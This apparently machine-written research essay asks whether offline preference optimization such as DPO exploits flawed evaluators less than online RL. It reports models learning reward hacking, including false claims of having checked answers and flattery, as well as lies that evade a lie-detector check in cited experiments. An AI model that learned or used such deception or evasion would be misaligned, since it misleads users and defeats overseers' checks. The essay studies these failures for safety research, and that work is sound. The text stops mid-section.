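# Is offline preference optimization safer because it exploits evaluators less?

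## Training on preferences with a fixed dataset or with fresh samples

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Developers take two responses to the same request, have a person or another AI system pick the better one, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones picked. In offline preference optimization, they collect all the rated pairs first and then train on that fixed set. In online training, the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, and an evaluator scores them. An evaluator is anything that judges responses, such as a human rater, a model that imitates raters, an AI judge or a program that checks answers.

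The best-known offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It is far simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and it spread quickly among developers of open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as recent models that used DPO or a variant, and says the method can produce a solid model but not the best one. Some people also think DPO is safer. They argue that a model which never tries its responses out on an evaluator cannot search for the evaluator's mistakes. Judging that argument requires knowing how both kinds of training work, because they have more in common than their names suggest.

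### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. Raters are inconsistent, so a single comparison says little about how much better the winner is. The Bradley-Terry model gets numbers out of many comparisons by supposing that every response has a score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

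P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the first wins with probability σ(1), or about 73%. A gap of 3 would give about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

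The Bradley-Terry model is an idealization. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a small example that it cannot fit. Three raters each rank three responses consistently, but in their pooled votes, two thirds prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. Standard reward models and DPO both assume Bradley-Terry, so this weakness gives neither an advantage over the other.

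Developers fit a reward model to preference pairs so that it can give any response a score. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the winner scores well above the loser. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first response and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. Online training needs the reward model to score responses quite unlike any in its pairs, but its scores for those responses are the least trustworthy.

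Simply maximizing the score would let the model drift anywhere, so the usual objective charges for drift:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a copy from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π produces, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

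Suppose that only two responses are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, and that the reference model produces each half the time. Moving to an 80/20 split in favor of the better response raises the expected reward from 1.5 to 1.8 and creates a divergence of 0.19 from the reference model. The penalty, which is β times the divergence, is 0.02 at β = 0.1, well below the gain of 0.3, but at β = 2 it is 0.39, which exceeds the gain.

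### One step of online training

Online methods optimize this objective by trial and error. Two of the most widely used are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and GRPO is easier to follow. Zeng and colleagues describe both as protocols, and one step of GRPO works as follows.

The current model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the evaluator scores them. For example, four responses might score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean, 3, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.87. The results, called advantages, are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) of the fourth response more probable and every token of the first two less probable, in proportion to the advantages. The changed model writes the responses for the next step.

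The KL penalty and clipping both keep the steps small. With clipping, once a token of a well-scored response has become, for example, 20% more probable than it was when the model wrote the sample, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. PPO uses the same clipping but needs only one response per prompt, because a second network, the critic, estimates the expected score. The algorithm uses that estimate to compute an advantage for each token. GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline instead, which saves the memory a critic would need.

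For mathematics and programming, developers often compute the score with a program instead of a reward model. The program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. In one set of rules that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, a fully matching answer earns 2 points, a mismatch loses 1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer loses 2.

Whatever the evaluator is, the update uses its score as if it were correct. If the fourth response scored 6 because of an evaluator error, the update reinforces it as strongly as it would a good answer with the same score.

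### From the same objective to DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and reaches a loss that needs no sampling at all. The first step is to hold the reward r fixed and ask which model would be best for it. The answer has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that this is the optimum, one can rewrite the objective for a given prompt as

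β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. In the example with scores of 2 and 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the optimum gives the better response 73% of the probability at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

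As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over every possible response to get Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so the subtraction removes it:

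P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and fits it to the recorded preferences. The loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The quantity β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. The language model itself serves as the reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

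For example, if β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −50 and the loser −48, the loss for the pair starts at log 2, or 0.69, because π_θ equals π_ref before training and both implicit rewards are zero. (Log-probabilities this low are normal because any particular response of some length is very improbable.) If training then moves the winner to −46 and the loser to −54, the implicit rewards become 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the winner is preferred is 73% and the loss is 0.31, the same as for the reward model with scores of 2 and 1.

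This pair also gets less weight in the gradient as the ranking improves. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, gives the weight as σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner), which here falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, though. If training had lowered the winner's log-probability to −52 and the loser's to −60, that gap would again be 1 and the loss again 0.31, but the model would be less likely to write the winning response than before.

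No step of this calculation uses an evaluator. The evaluator had already marked one response in each pair as the winner, and those labels stay the same whatever the model does afterwards.

Replacing π* with π_θ loses a guarantee. The formula for π* multiplies by the reference model's probability, so a response that the reference model would never write keeps zero probability. The DPO loss does not guarantee this. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses. The reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two and gives none to the third, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. Under the original objective, all the probability goes to the first response. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second response has zero probability and the first has some, so the rest may go to the third response,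 about which the data contain no information. The equivalence between DPO and the original objective therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how far the training data include the responses that the trained model may produce.

### Fixed data, reward models and losses

People often compare DPO with "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by which they mean training a reward model and then running PPO. The two differ in three ways: whether the training responses are fixed or freshly sampled, whether a reward model is used, and which loss updates the model. Each can be changed separately, which matters because a safety argument about sampling concerns only the source of the responses.

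In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. With s = 1, the newest model generates every batch, which is fully online training. With s = ∞, the starting model generates every response, which is offline training. They also tried s = 5, 10 and 100. In iterated offline training, developers train on a whole dataset, have the resulting model generate new responses, rate those, and train again. This method is towards the offline end of the range.

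DPO's loss needs no reward model, but the same experiments show that offline training can still use one to label the data. For ordinary user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues had a reward model score several responses to each prompt, then took the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest as the loser. For mathematics, a checking program sorted responses into right and wrong, and each pair contained one of each.

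DPO belongs to a family of methods called direct alignment algorithms. *BPO* (2024) compares three of them, DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose losses are all functions of how far training has shifted the log-odds of the winner over the loser. In the pair computed above, the shift is 10. The DPO loss keeps falling as the shift grows, however large it already is. The IPO loss has a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 here, so it would reduce the shift. The SLiC loss reaches zero at 1/β, which is 10 here, so it would stop increasing the shift. In practice, developers tune β separately for each method. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the same three losses in an offline form, which uses a fixed set of pairs, and an online form, in which a trained preference model picks the winners.

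Online DPO is the clearest case of the separation. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the current model write two responses to each prompt, asked a larger language model which was better, and applied the ordinary DPO loss to the pair. This method uses no reward model or reinforcement-learning algorithm, but every update depends on an evaluator's judgment of text the model has just written. The evaluator's preferences also affected the model's responses, whose average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40 when Guo and colleagues told the evaluator to prefer shorter ones.

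| Method | Training responses | Reward model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human-rated pairs | fixed | no | DPO |
| DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model | fixed | yes, before training | DPO |
| Online DPO with an AI judge | fresh | no | DPO |
| Online DPO with a reward model | fresh | yes, during training | DPO |
| PPO or GRPO with a reward model | fresh | yes, during training | clipped reinforcement |
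| GRPO with a checking program | fresh | no | clipped reinforcement |

Human raters in the study by Guo and colleagues preferred online DPO's summaries to offline DPO's in 64% of comparisons and the reverse in 8%, and online IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions by similar or larger margins. But the labeller also differed, since the offline runs used human labels and the online runs used an AI judge. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the labeller constant, changing the source of the responses made a much bigger difference than changing the loss. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests in which another AI model picks the better response, offline DPO won 53% of comparisons against the benchmark's baseline, online DPO 83% and GRPO 75%.

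The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) cite earlier work in which PPO, run on static data, performed about as well as offline DPO. They also read the literature as showing that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap to standard PPO, so the loss may still have some effect.

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "online" and "offline" for whether data collection continues during training, and "on-policy" and "off-policy" for whether the current model wrote the responses. The two distinctions cause some confusion and usually coincide in preference training, but they differ when developers have the starting model write the fixed dataset. The data then match the model at the first update and match it less closely at every later one. Guo and colleagues distinguish this gap from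 the mismatch that exists from the start when another model wrote the data. Online training can also rely on an outdated reward model, which usually stays fixed after its own training ends and so scores fresh responses using what it learned from old comparisons.

### Exploitation, inheritance and overoptimization

A model exploits its evaluator when training on the evaluator's scores teaches it to produce responses that are scored above their true worth. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an evaluator deliberately biased in favour of responses whose final answer copies a supplied hint. A model that always copies the hint is guaranteed a minimum score but is right only 30% of the time. Under online training, some sampled responses will happen to copy the hint and score too high, and the update will make copying more common in the next batch.

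An inherited fault is a bad trait that the model picks up from the labels or from the models that wrote the data, without any search for it. Lambert mentions a recipe, used for Olmo 3, in which a model with 32 billion parameters writes the preferred responses and one with 0.6 billion writes the rejected ones. If the larger model had a habit of stating guesses as facts and the smaller one did so less often, DPO would strengthen that habit along with everything else that distinguishes the two. Anyone could have found the habit in the dataset before training began.

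Overoptimization occurs when true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. In the summarization experiment of Guo and colleagues, offline DPO's win rate over the starting model rose at first, then dropped sharply at around step 3,500. They attributed the drop to overfitting on the fixed pairs. Gemini Pro, which judged the win rate, was not used in training, so the model could not have been exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes such declines to a mismatch between training, which uses the reference model's responses, and use, where the model has to continue from its own text.

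Overoptimization is a course of events, and exploitation is one possible cause of it. Exploitation and inheritance can produce the same behaviour. A model might copy hints because it sampled responses that did so and the evaluator scored them too generously, or because the preferred responses in a fixed dataset happened to copy them. Nobody could tell which from the finished model alone.

Offline preference optimization removes one cause of bad behaviour, because training does not search for responses that an evaluator overrates. Whether the resulting model is safer also depends on the faults it learns from its data and the damage that the loss can do even without an evaluator.

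## How sampling from the model in training finds an evaluator's errors

The argument that offline training is safer begins with the errors of evaluators. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Every evaluator overrates some responses.
2. Online training finds those responses, because the model keeps writing new text, the evaluator scores it, and each update makes high-scoring text more common.
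3. Offline training cannot search in this way, because the evaluator rates a fixed set of responses before training begins.
4. A fixed set contains few of the evaluator's errors, and those few do little damage.
5. Offline training does not cause equally bad behaviour by some other route.

If all five premises hold, a model trained offline will be safer than one trained online with the same evaluator. Advocates usually say that the two methods differ in search, but don't state the last two premises.

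Roger Dearnaley's *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes this case at the greatest length. Dearnaley describes reinforcement learning as a contest between a learner and a rater, in which training will almost certainly exploit any flaw that is no harder to exploit than the desired behaviour is to learn. In online training, a footnote explains, the learner controls which responses the rater sees, so a flaw anywhere can matter, whereas in offline training the rater only has to be accurate on the responses in the dataset. Dearnaley considers online training the more dangerous of the two, but thinks offline reinforcement learning is also dangerous because the trained model will write different responses from the ones the rater scored. Dearnaley recommends imitating carefully chosen examples instead.

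*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) presents DPO as an answer to the cost, instability and "reward hacking" (the usual name for evaluator exploitation) of reinforcement learning. In *BiasGRPO* (2026), Reddy, Yang and Zhai write that DPO is less prone to reward hacking because it uses a precollected dataset, and they cite Allam's *BiasDPO* (2024). Allam makes the same claim but gives a different reason, that DPO needs no separate reward model.

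That reason is weak, because reward models often label the pairs for DPO, and people and AI judges make mistakes too. Neither paper measured exploitation. Allam trained a small model on about 1,100 pairs and tested it for social bias, without a reinforcement-learning run for comparison. Reddy and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, which queried a reward model throughout training, and GRPO did better on every bias benchmark. But the DPO run learned from prewritten responses, not from that reward model's scores, so the result is weak evidence of which method exploits a given evaluator more. A worked example shows a better argument for the claim about fixed data than these citations provide.

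### A rare exploit in a fixed set and in an online run

Suppose the reference model ends one in 10,000 responses with a false claim to have checked its answer. The evaluator gives these responses 2 points more than good, honest ones. For simplicity, all responses without the false claim get the same score.

A fixed set of 20,000 responses from the reference model, enough for 10,000 pairs, will contain about two of these exploits. There is a 14% chance that it will contain none. Real datasets are often of roughly this size. Reddy and colleagues used 20,999 prompts with two responses each, and *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes an AI agent for long research tasks, used about 21,000 pairs. (Its developers chose DPO to avoid the expense of online training, not for safety. They also built their pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each task, and a selection like that can raise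 the number of exploits among the winners.)

In an online run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses per step, the model writes 512,000 responses. It would produce about 51 exploits even if training didn't change how often it produces them.

Most of that difference comes from the number of responses. A fixed set of 512,000 responses would also contain about 51 exploits, and fixed sets can be large. For one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 25,000 prompts. That makes 100,000 responses, about as many as the PPO run in the same experiment used in 98 steps, at 1,024 responses per step. If the danger of online training came from the number of responses scored, a short online run would be no worse than a large fixed dataset.

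No fixed set of responses can reproduce the feedback from scores to later samples. At 512 responses per step, the first exploit will turn up after about 20 steps on average. Suppose the algorithm is GRPO and the exploit appears in a group of eight responses to one prompt, where the other seven are honest and all score the same. The advantages are +2.65 for the exploit and −0.38 for each of the others. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same, and the update just as strong, if the evaluator had overrated the exploit by 0.01 points instead of 2.

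The next samples then come from a model that is a little more likely to make the false claim. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step raises the odds of an exploit by 1%:

| After step | Exploits as a share of responses | Exploits met so far | Exploits met if the share had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 9 | 5 |
| 500 | 1.4% | 730 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 58,000 | 51 |

A real run would be less smooth. Exploits wouldn't become more common until the first one appeared, their growth would depend on the learning rate, and the KL penalty would slow that growth as the model moved away from the reference model. But the table shows why the search works. For the first hundred steps, the run looks almost the same as random sampling. By step 500, each batch contains about seven exploits, and the update can reinforce the behavior each time one appears, while a full pass through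 the offline data still includes only two.

By the same arithmetic, an online run of this size will almost certainly never sample an exploit with a probability of one in a billion, and an update cannot reinforce a response that is never sampled. Dearnaley's "almost certainly" is therefore too strong for isolated, very rare exploits.

Online training can still reach some very improbable responses through intermediate steps. Suppose the evaluator gives one extra point for a false claim of checking and another for an invented citation, and the reference model independently produces each in one response out of 10,000. Both appear together once in 100 million responses. But once training has made the false claim appear in half of all responses, the combination appears once in 20,000, or about once every 39 steps. This only works if each part raises the score by itself, so an exploit that raises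 the score only when complete remains out of reach.

In a lecture from the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert discusses a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. A new reward signal based on users' ratings had overpowered the main rewards. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to improve. The model did well on standard benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, but expert testers thought something felt off. The case shows how strongly training can amplify a habit, but it is weaker evidence that sampling from the model finds rare errors, because flattery is common in ordinary text and a fixed dataset with the same ratings would have contained plenty of it.

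Sampling from the model in training can find an evaluator's errors only if the evaluator scores the samples. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes HyPO, a method that samples new responses without scoring them. It applies the DPO loss to a fixed set of pairs and uses new responses from the current model only to estimate and limit the KL divergence from the reference model. Since no evaluator sees the new responses, the method cannot identify any that would have scored too high.

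### The exploit's share at the optimum

The objective matters as well as the search, because it determines where training would end up if it ran to completion. At the optimum π* of the KL-regularized objective, a response that scores 2 points higher than the alternatives has its odds multiplied by exp(2/β).

With β = 0.5 the multiplier is about 55, and the exploit's share rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%. With β = 0.2 the multiplier is about 22,000 and the share is 69%. With β = 0.1 it is about 485 million, and the optimal model makes the false claim in more than 99.99% of its responses. These values of β are realistic. *Direct Preference Optimization* used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing posts from Reddit. (The value means something only in relation to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.)

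A short formula gives the size of the error at which an exploit with reference probability p takes up half of all responses:

score advantage = β · log((1 − p)/p)

For p = 1/10,000 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.92 points. For an exploit a hundred times rarer, it is 1.38 points, only 50% more. Because of the logarithm, rarity gives little protection at the optimum. If the exploit with a probability of one in a billion scored 2 points above everything else and β were 0.1, it would make up about a third of the optimal model's responses, even though an online run would practically never find it.

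So online training also benefits from incomplete search. Its objective assigns high probability to exploits that training never samples, and the finished model lacks them only for that reason. Offline and online training differ in how much of the response space they explore, so the advantage of offline training is one of degree.

Raising β protects against exploits more directly. At β = 0.5, a model that always made the false claim would gain 2 points but lose about 4.6 to the penalty. Online training can also use a higher β, which limits real improvements as well as false ones. If a response that truly deserved 2 extra points had a reference probability of one in 10,000, the optimal model would also give it about 0.5% of the time.

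### Why DPO has the same optimum

Although DPO's loss looks very different from an evaluator's score, a model trained on comparisons does go to such extremes when there is enough data. The example shows how this happens.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an evaluator that scores the exploit 2 points higher than an honest answer prefers it in 88% of comparisons. Suppose that the dataset contains a great many comparisons between these two responses, and let q be the probability that the model in training implicitly assigns to the exploit winning. The average DPO loss is then

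−0.88 · log q − 0.12 · log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 0.88, where the exploit's implicit reward is 2 points above the honest answer's. The implicit reward is β times the change in log-probability, so at β = 0.1, a gap of 2 points requires the exploit's log-probability to rise by 20 relative to the honest answer's. This multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, the same multiplier as under the online objective. If the evaluator prefers the exploit 88% of the time, the trained model gives it more than 99.99% of the time.

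The same reasoning applies to every pair of responses. If all the implicit gaps match the evaluator's score gaps, the implicit rewards equal the scores up to a constant for each prompt, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes that constant. The only model that meets these conditions is π*, the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any set of scores in this way, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. They present this as a strength, since DPO loses no generality by dispensing with a reward model, but the proof covers mistaken scores as well as correct ones.

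DPO differs in this respect from the imitation that Dearnaley recommends, although both use fixed data. By Dearnaley's reasoning, a model that learns to imitate a dataset with 1% bad behaviour should behave badly about 1% of the time on similar prompts. Imitation would leave the false claim in about one response in 10,000, and imitating only the winners would raise that to about 1.8 in 10,000, because exploits win more than their share of pairs. At the DPO optimum with β = 0.1, the claim would appear in nearly 100% of responses. Anyone who classes DPO with ordinary supervised learning because it has a classification loss and a fixed dataset will badly underestimate how far it can amplify a small error in the labels.

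The result needs unlimited data that cover every response, and real datasets fall far short of this. Song and colleagues call the general equivalence of DPO and reinforcement learning "folklore" that rests on the unrealistic assumption that the implicit reward is accurate for every response. They show that DPO is guaranteed to approach the optimum if and only if the data cover all responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) likewise proves that the optimum of the regularized objective need not minimize the DPO loss.

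A small dataset can even push DPO past the shared optimum. If the exploit appears in only one pair and wins, the data include none of the 12% of comparisons it would have lost, and nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing past 2. In practice, the end of training or the influence of other examples limits how far the gap grows.

Even with these qualifications, DPO's objective is not a safeguard. The qualifications concern limited data, which can keep the trained model away from the optimum and leave it with less of the exploit, more of it, or behaviour that the data never included. With unlimited data and the same evaluator and β, DPO would produce a model that uses the same exploit as often as one trained online. Any protection from offline training must therefore come from limited data and limited search.

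### How far limited data can protect

Developers normally improve a preference dataset by making it larger and more varied, but this also weakens the protection. A set with 200,000 responses would contain about 20 of the false claims instead of two, so DPO would have more of the evaluator's errors to learn from as well as more evidence about good behaviour.

Research on offline reinforcement learning outside language models supports this reading. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots and other agents on fixed recordings of earlier behaviour, after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On many datasets the agents still did well. In one task, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the behaviour in the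 recordings, and they stayed upright for longer. The effect appeared with five offline algorithms. Online reinforcement learning, by contrast, is known to be sensitive to errors in the reward.

Li and colleagues trace this effect to two conditions, so it isn't strong evidence for offline safety in general. The first condition is pessimism. Many offline algorithms assume that unfamiliar actions will turn out badly, so the agent learns to stay within situations that the recordings cover. The second is a helpful bias in the data. Recordings often stop soon after something goes wrong, so an agent that stays in familiar situations for a long time will also tend to avoid failure. In a simple grid world, for example, the recordings ended when an agent touched lava but continued when it reached a key. A pessimistic algorithm learned to go to the key even with wrong rewards.

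DPO lacks the pessimism, because its loss contains no penalty for unfamiliar responses. Preference data also lack the helpful bias, at least in the same form, because every pair includes a response that the evaluator rejected. Staying close to the dataset therefore does not ensure good behaviour, since the model learns which response in each pair to follow from the evaluator's labels. The robot experiments do match the arithmetic on one point, because Li and colleagues found that wider coverage can make offline training more sensitive to wrong rewards, even though it improves the best result available with correct ones. They also warn that offline training on a dataset with a harmful bias may go wrong even with the right rewards.

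Song and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite of what advocates of offline safety claim. They say their results on coverage explain why online methods are less prone to reward hacking in practice. They argue that online training limits how far the model drifts from the reference model because it measures the KL divergence on the model's own responses. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the divergence at the optimum cannot exceed 2R/β. DPO limits drift only on the responses in its data, so its divergence has no such bound.

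That is a real advantage, but it does not rule out the exploit in the example. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20. A model could satisfy it while putting all its probability on a response that the reference model writes once in 485 million attempts. Their guarantee of good performance also assumes only that the reward model has a small average error on the reference model's responses. Overrating one response in 10,000 by 2 points adds just 0.0004 to the average squared error, so a reward model with this flaw could seem very accurate. The guarantee multiplies the square root of that error, 0.02, by the largest factor by which training could increase any response's probability. For the exploit alone this factor is 10,000, which gives a bound on the loss of quality on the order of 200 points. That bound is useless when the reward model overrates the exploit by only 2 points.

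People disagree partly because they have different errors in mind. Online training finds errors among responses that the model already writes occasionally, and its KL penalty limits how far the model shifts to exploit them. Offline training does not search for such errors, but it constrains the model's behaviour less outside the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the risk for both methods as optimizing either a reward model or a direct objective beyond the coverage of the preference data.

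### Which premises need experiments

Part of the case for offline safety follows from arithmetic and theory alone. We can safely assume that reward models, human raters and AI judges all overrate some responses, though a program that checks formal proofs may be close to an exception. Online training finds and amplifies these errors if the model already produces the overrated responses occasionally or can reach them through steps that each raise the score. A single round of training on responses fixed in advance cannot search for new errors, whatever the loss function, but iterated offline training restores some of the feedback that makes this search possible.

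The premise that a fixed set contains few errors and that these do little damage is much less secure. It is plausible for errors as rare as one in 10,000. But if the reference model made the false claim in 5% of its responses, the set of 20,000 would contain about 1,000 examples, most of them labelled as winners, and DPO would have plenty of examples to learn the habit from. Theory gives no reliable estimate of how strongly a finite run would amplify the habit, so researchers have to train models both ways against the same flawed evaluator and compare the results.

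Whether offline training causes equal harm by other routes is also an empirical question, which Rafailov and colleagues left to future work in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They noticed a slight fall in performance during one training run and asked whether it might be a form of overoptimization.

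## Experiments that give both methods the same flawed evaluator

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran the most direct test so far of whether offline training exploits an evaluator less. They trained models with GRPO and with DPO on labels that depended on an imperfect lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the GRPO models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The DPO models did so less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. This supports the claim that offline training exploits evaluators less, though not because the fixed dataset contained few errors.

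### An honesty check that misses some lies

Cundy and Gleave had several large AI models write about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts given to an assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened to an app's recommendations. The truthful answer says that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, while the deceptive one says that everything has been normal.

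The honesty check was a small classifier that read the language model's internal activity and flagged probable lies. Cundy and Gleave could choose what share of lies it caught by making it stricter or more lenient. They simulated two labellers. A cheap one usually preferred a lie to the truth unless the check flagged it, and a careful one reviewed the flagged answers and usually rejected the lies. A missed lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores in each pair into each answer's chance of being preferred.

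DPO trained directly on the resulting pairs. For GRPO, Cundy and Gleave fitted a reward model to the same pairs and used it to score new responses. Both methods started from the same reference model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had first been trained to imitate the winning answers. GRPO sampled about 150,000 responses, while DPO made two passes over the roughly 120,000 responses in the fixed pairs. The gap in outcomes therefore can't come simply from online training having many more responses to learn from.

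Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models on 100 test prompts. The third column below, derived from the scores, gives the share of comparisons that a lie would win on average.

| Method | Detection rate | Comparisons a lie would win | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |

The GRPO model lied almost every time under the weakest check, even though lies lost most comparisons. Under the strongest check, GRPO produced a model at least as honest as the DPO one, so online training on a flawed evaluator doesn't always produce a model that exploits it.

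### Why DPO stayed mostly honest

At a detection rate of 70%, the check misses about 18,000 of the roughly 60,000 lies in the dataset, and those missed lies win about 13,000 comparisons. Evaluator errors are therefore far more common here than in the earlier worked example, where one response in 10,000 contained an exploit. The premise that a fixed dataset contains few such errors is false in this case, but DPO still did not learn to lie most of the time.

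Averages explain much of this. If the check catches a share d of lies, the chance that a lie beats a truthful answer is

(1 − d) · σ(2 − 1) + d · σ(−1 − 1) = 0.73 · (1 − d) + 0.12 · d

This falls below one half once d exceeds 38%. (Cundy and Gleave give the labeller's chance of choosing a caught lie as 5%, but their scores imply 12%. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up from the same group, use the same scores and give 12%. A gap of three points instead of two would produce 5%. With that figure the break-even point would be 34%, so the argument doesn't depend on which is right.)

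A learner that cannot identify which lies will pass the check can learn only from how often lies win on average. At a detection rate of 70%, lies lose 70% of their comparisons, so this learner should become more honest. But the lies that pass beat the truth 73% of the time, however few of them there are, and a learner that can identify them can learn from that rate instead.

Improving the check does little to change the optimum. Suppose the reference model lies in 20% of its answers and the check catches 99% of those lies. Missed lies then make up 0.2% of all answers. Each scores one point more than a truthful answer, so at β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's default, the optimal model multiplies the odds of a missed lie against a truthful answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. About 98% of its answers would be lies that the check misses. With enough data, DPO would have the same optimum, as the previous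 section showed. An accurate check and an offline method can each lead to an honest model in practice, but only by making the lies that the check misses harder to learn.

GRPO had better opportunities than DPO to learn which lies scored well. During GRPO training, the model wrote eight answers to each question and the reward model scored them all, so training could compare one lie with another and reinforce whichever scored higher. DPO had only one lie and one truthful answer for each question. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this made it hard for DPO to learn which features of a lie mattered.

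Their measurements of a second type of reward model fit this account. They trained it on the true scores instead of noisy choices between two answers, and GRPO then produced deceptive models up to a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. The second reward model recognized about 70% of the lies the check missed when the check caught 60% of lies, 35% when the check caught 88%, and almost none when the check caught nearly everything, because few examples remained to learn from. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this decline fully explains the sudden change in GRPO's behaviour, since the trained model's rate of lying changed far more steeply than the reward model's recognition of missed lies.

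The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because GRPO and DPO differed in their loss and in whether they used a reward model, as well as in where their responses came from. A run of online DPO with the same reward model would have isolated the source of the responses. Sampling is the most likely cause of the difference, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh responses mattered much more than the loss on ordinary tasks, but nobody has shown this for exploitation in this setting.

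### How much honesty DPO actually learned

The rate of lying under DPO rose smoothly as the check got worse. Cundy and Gleave point out that it stayed fairly close to the straight line expected from a model that simply copied the labellers' average preference. They take this as a sign that DPO learned little beyond that average.

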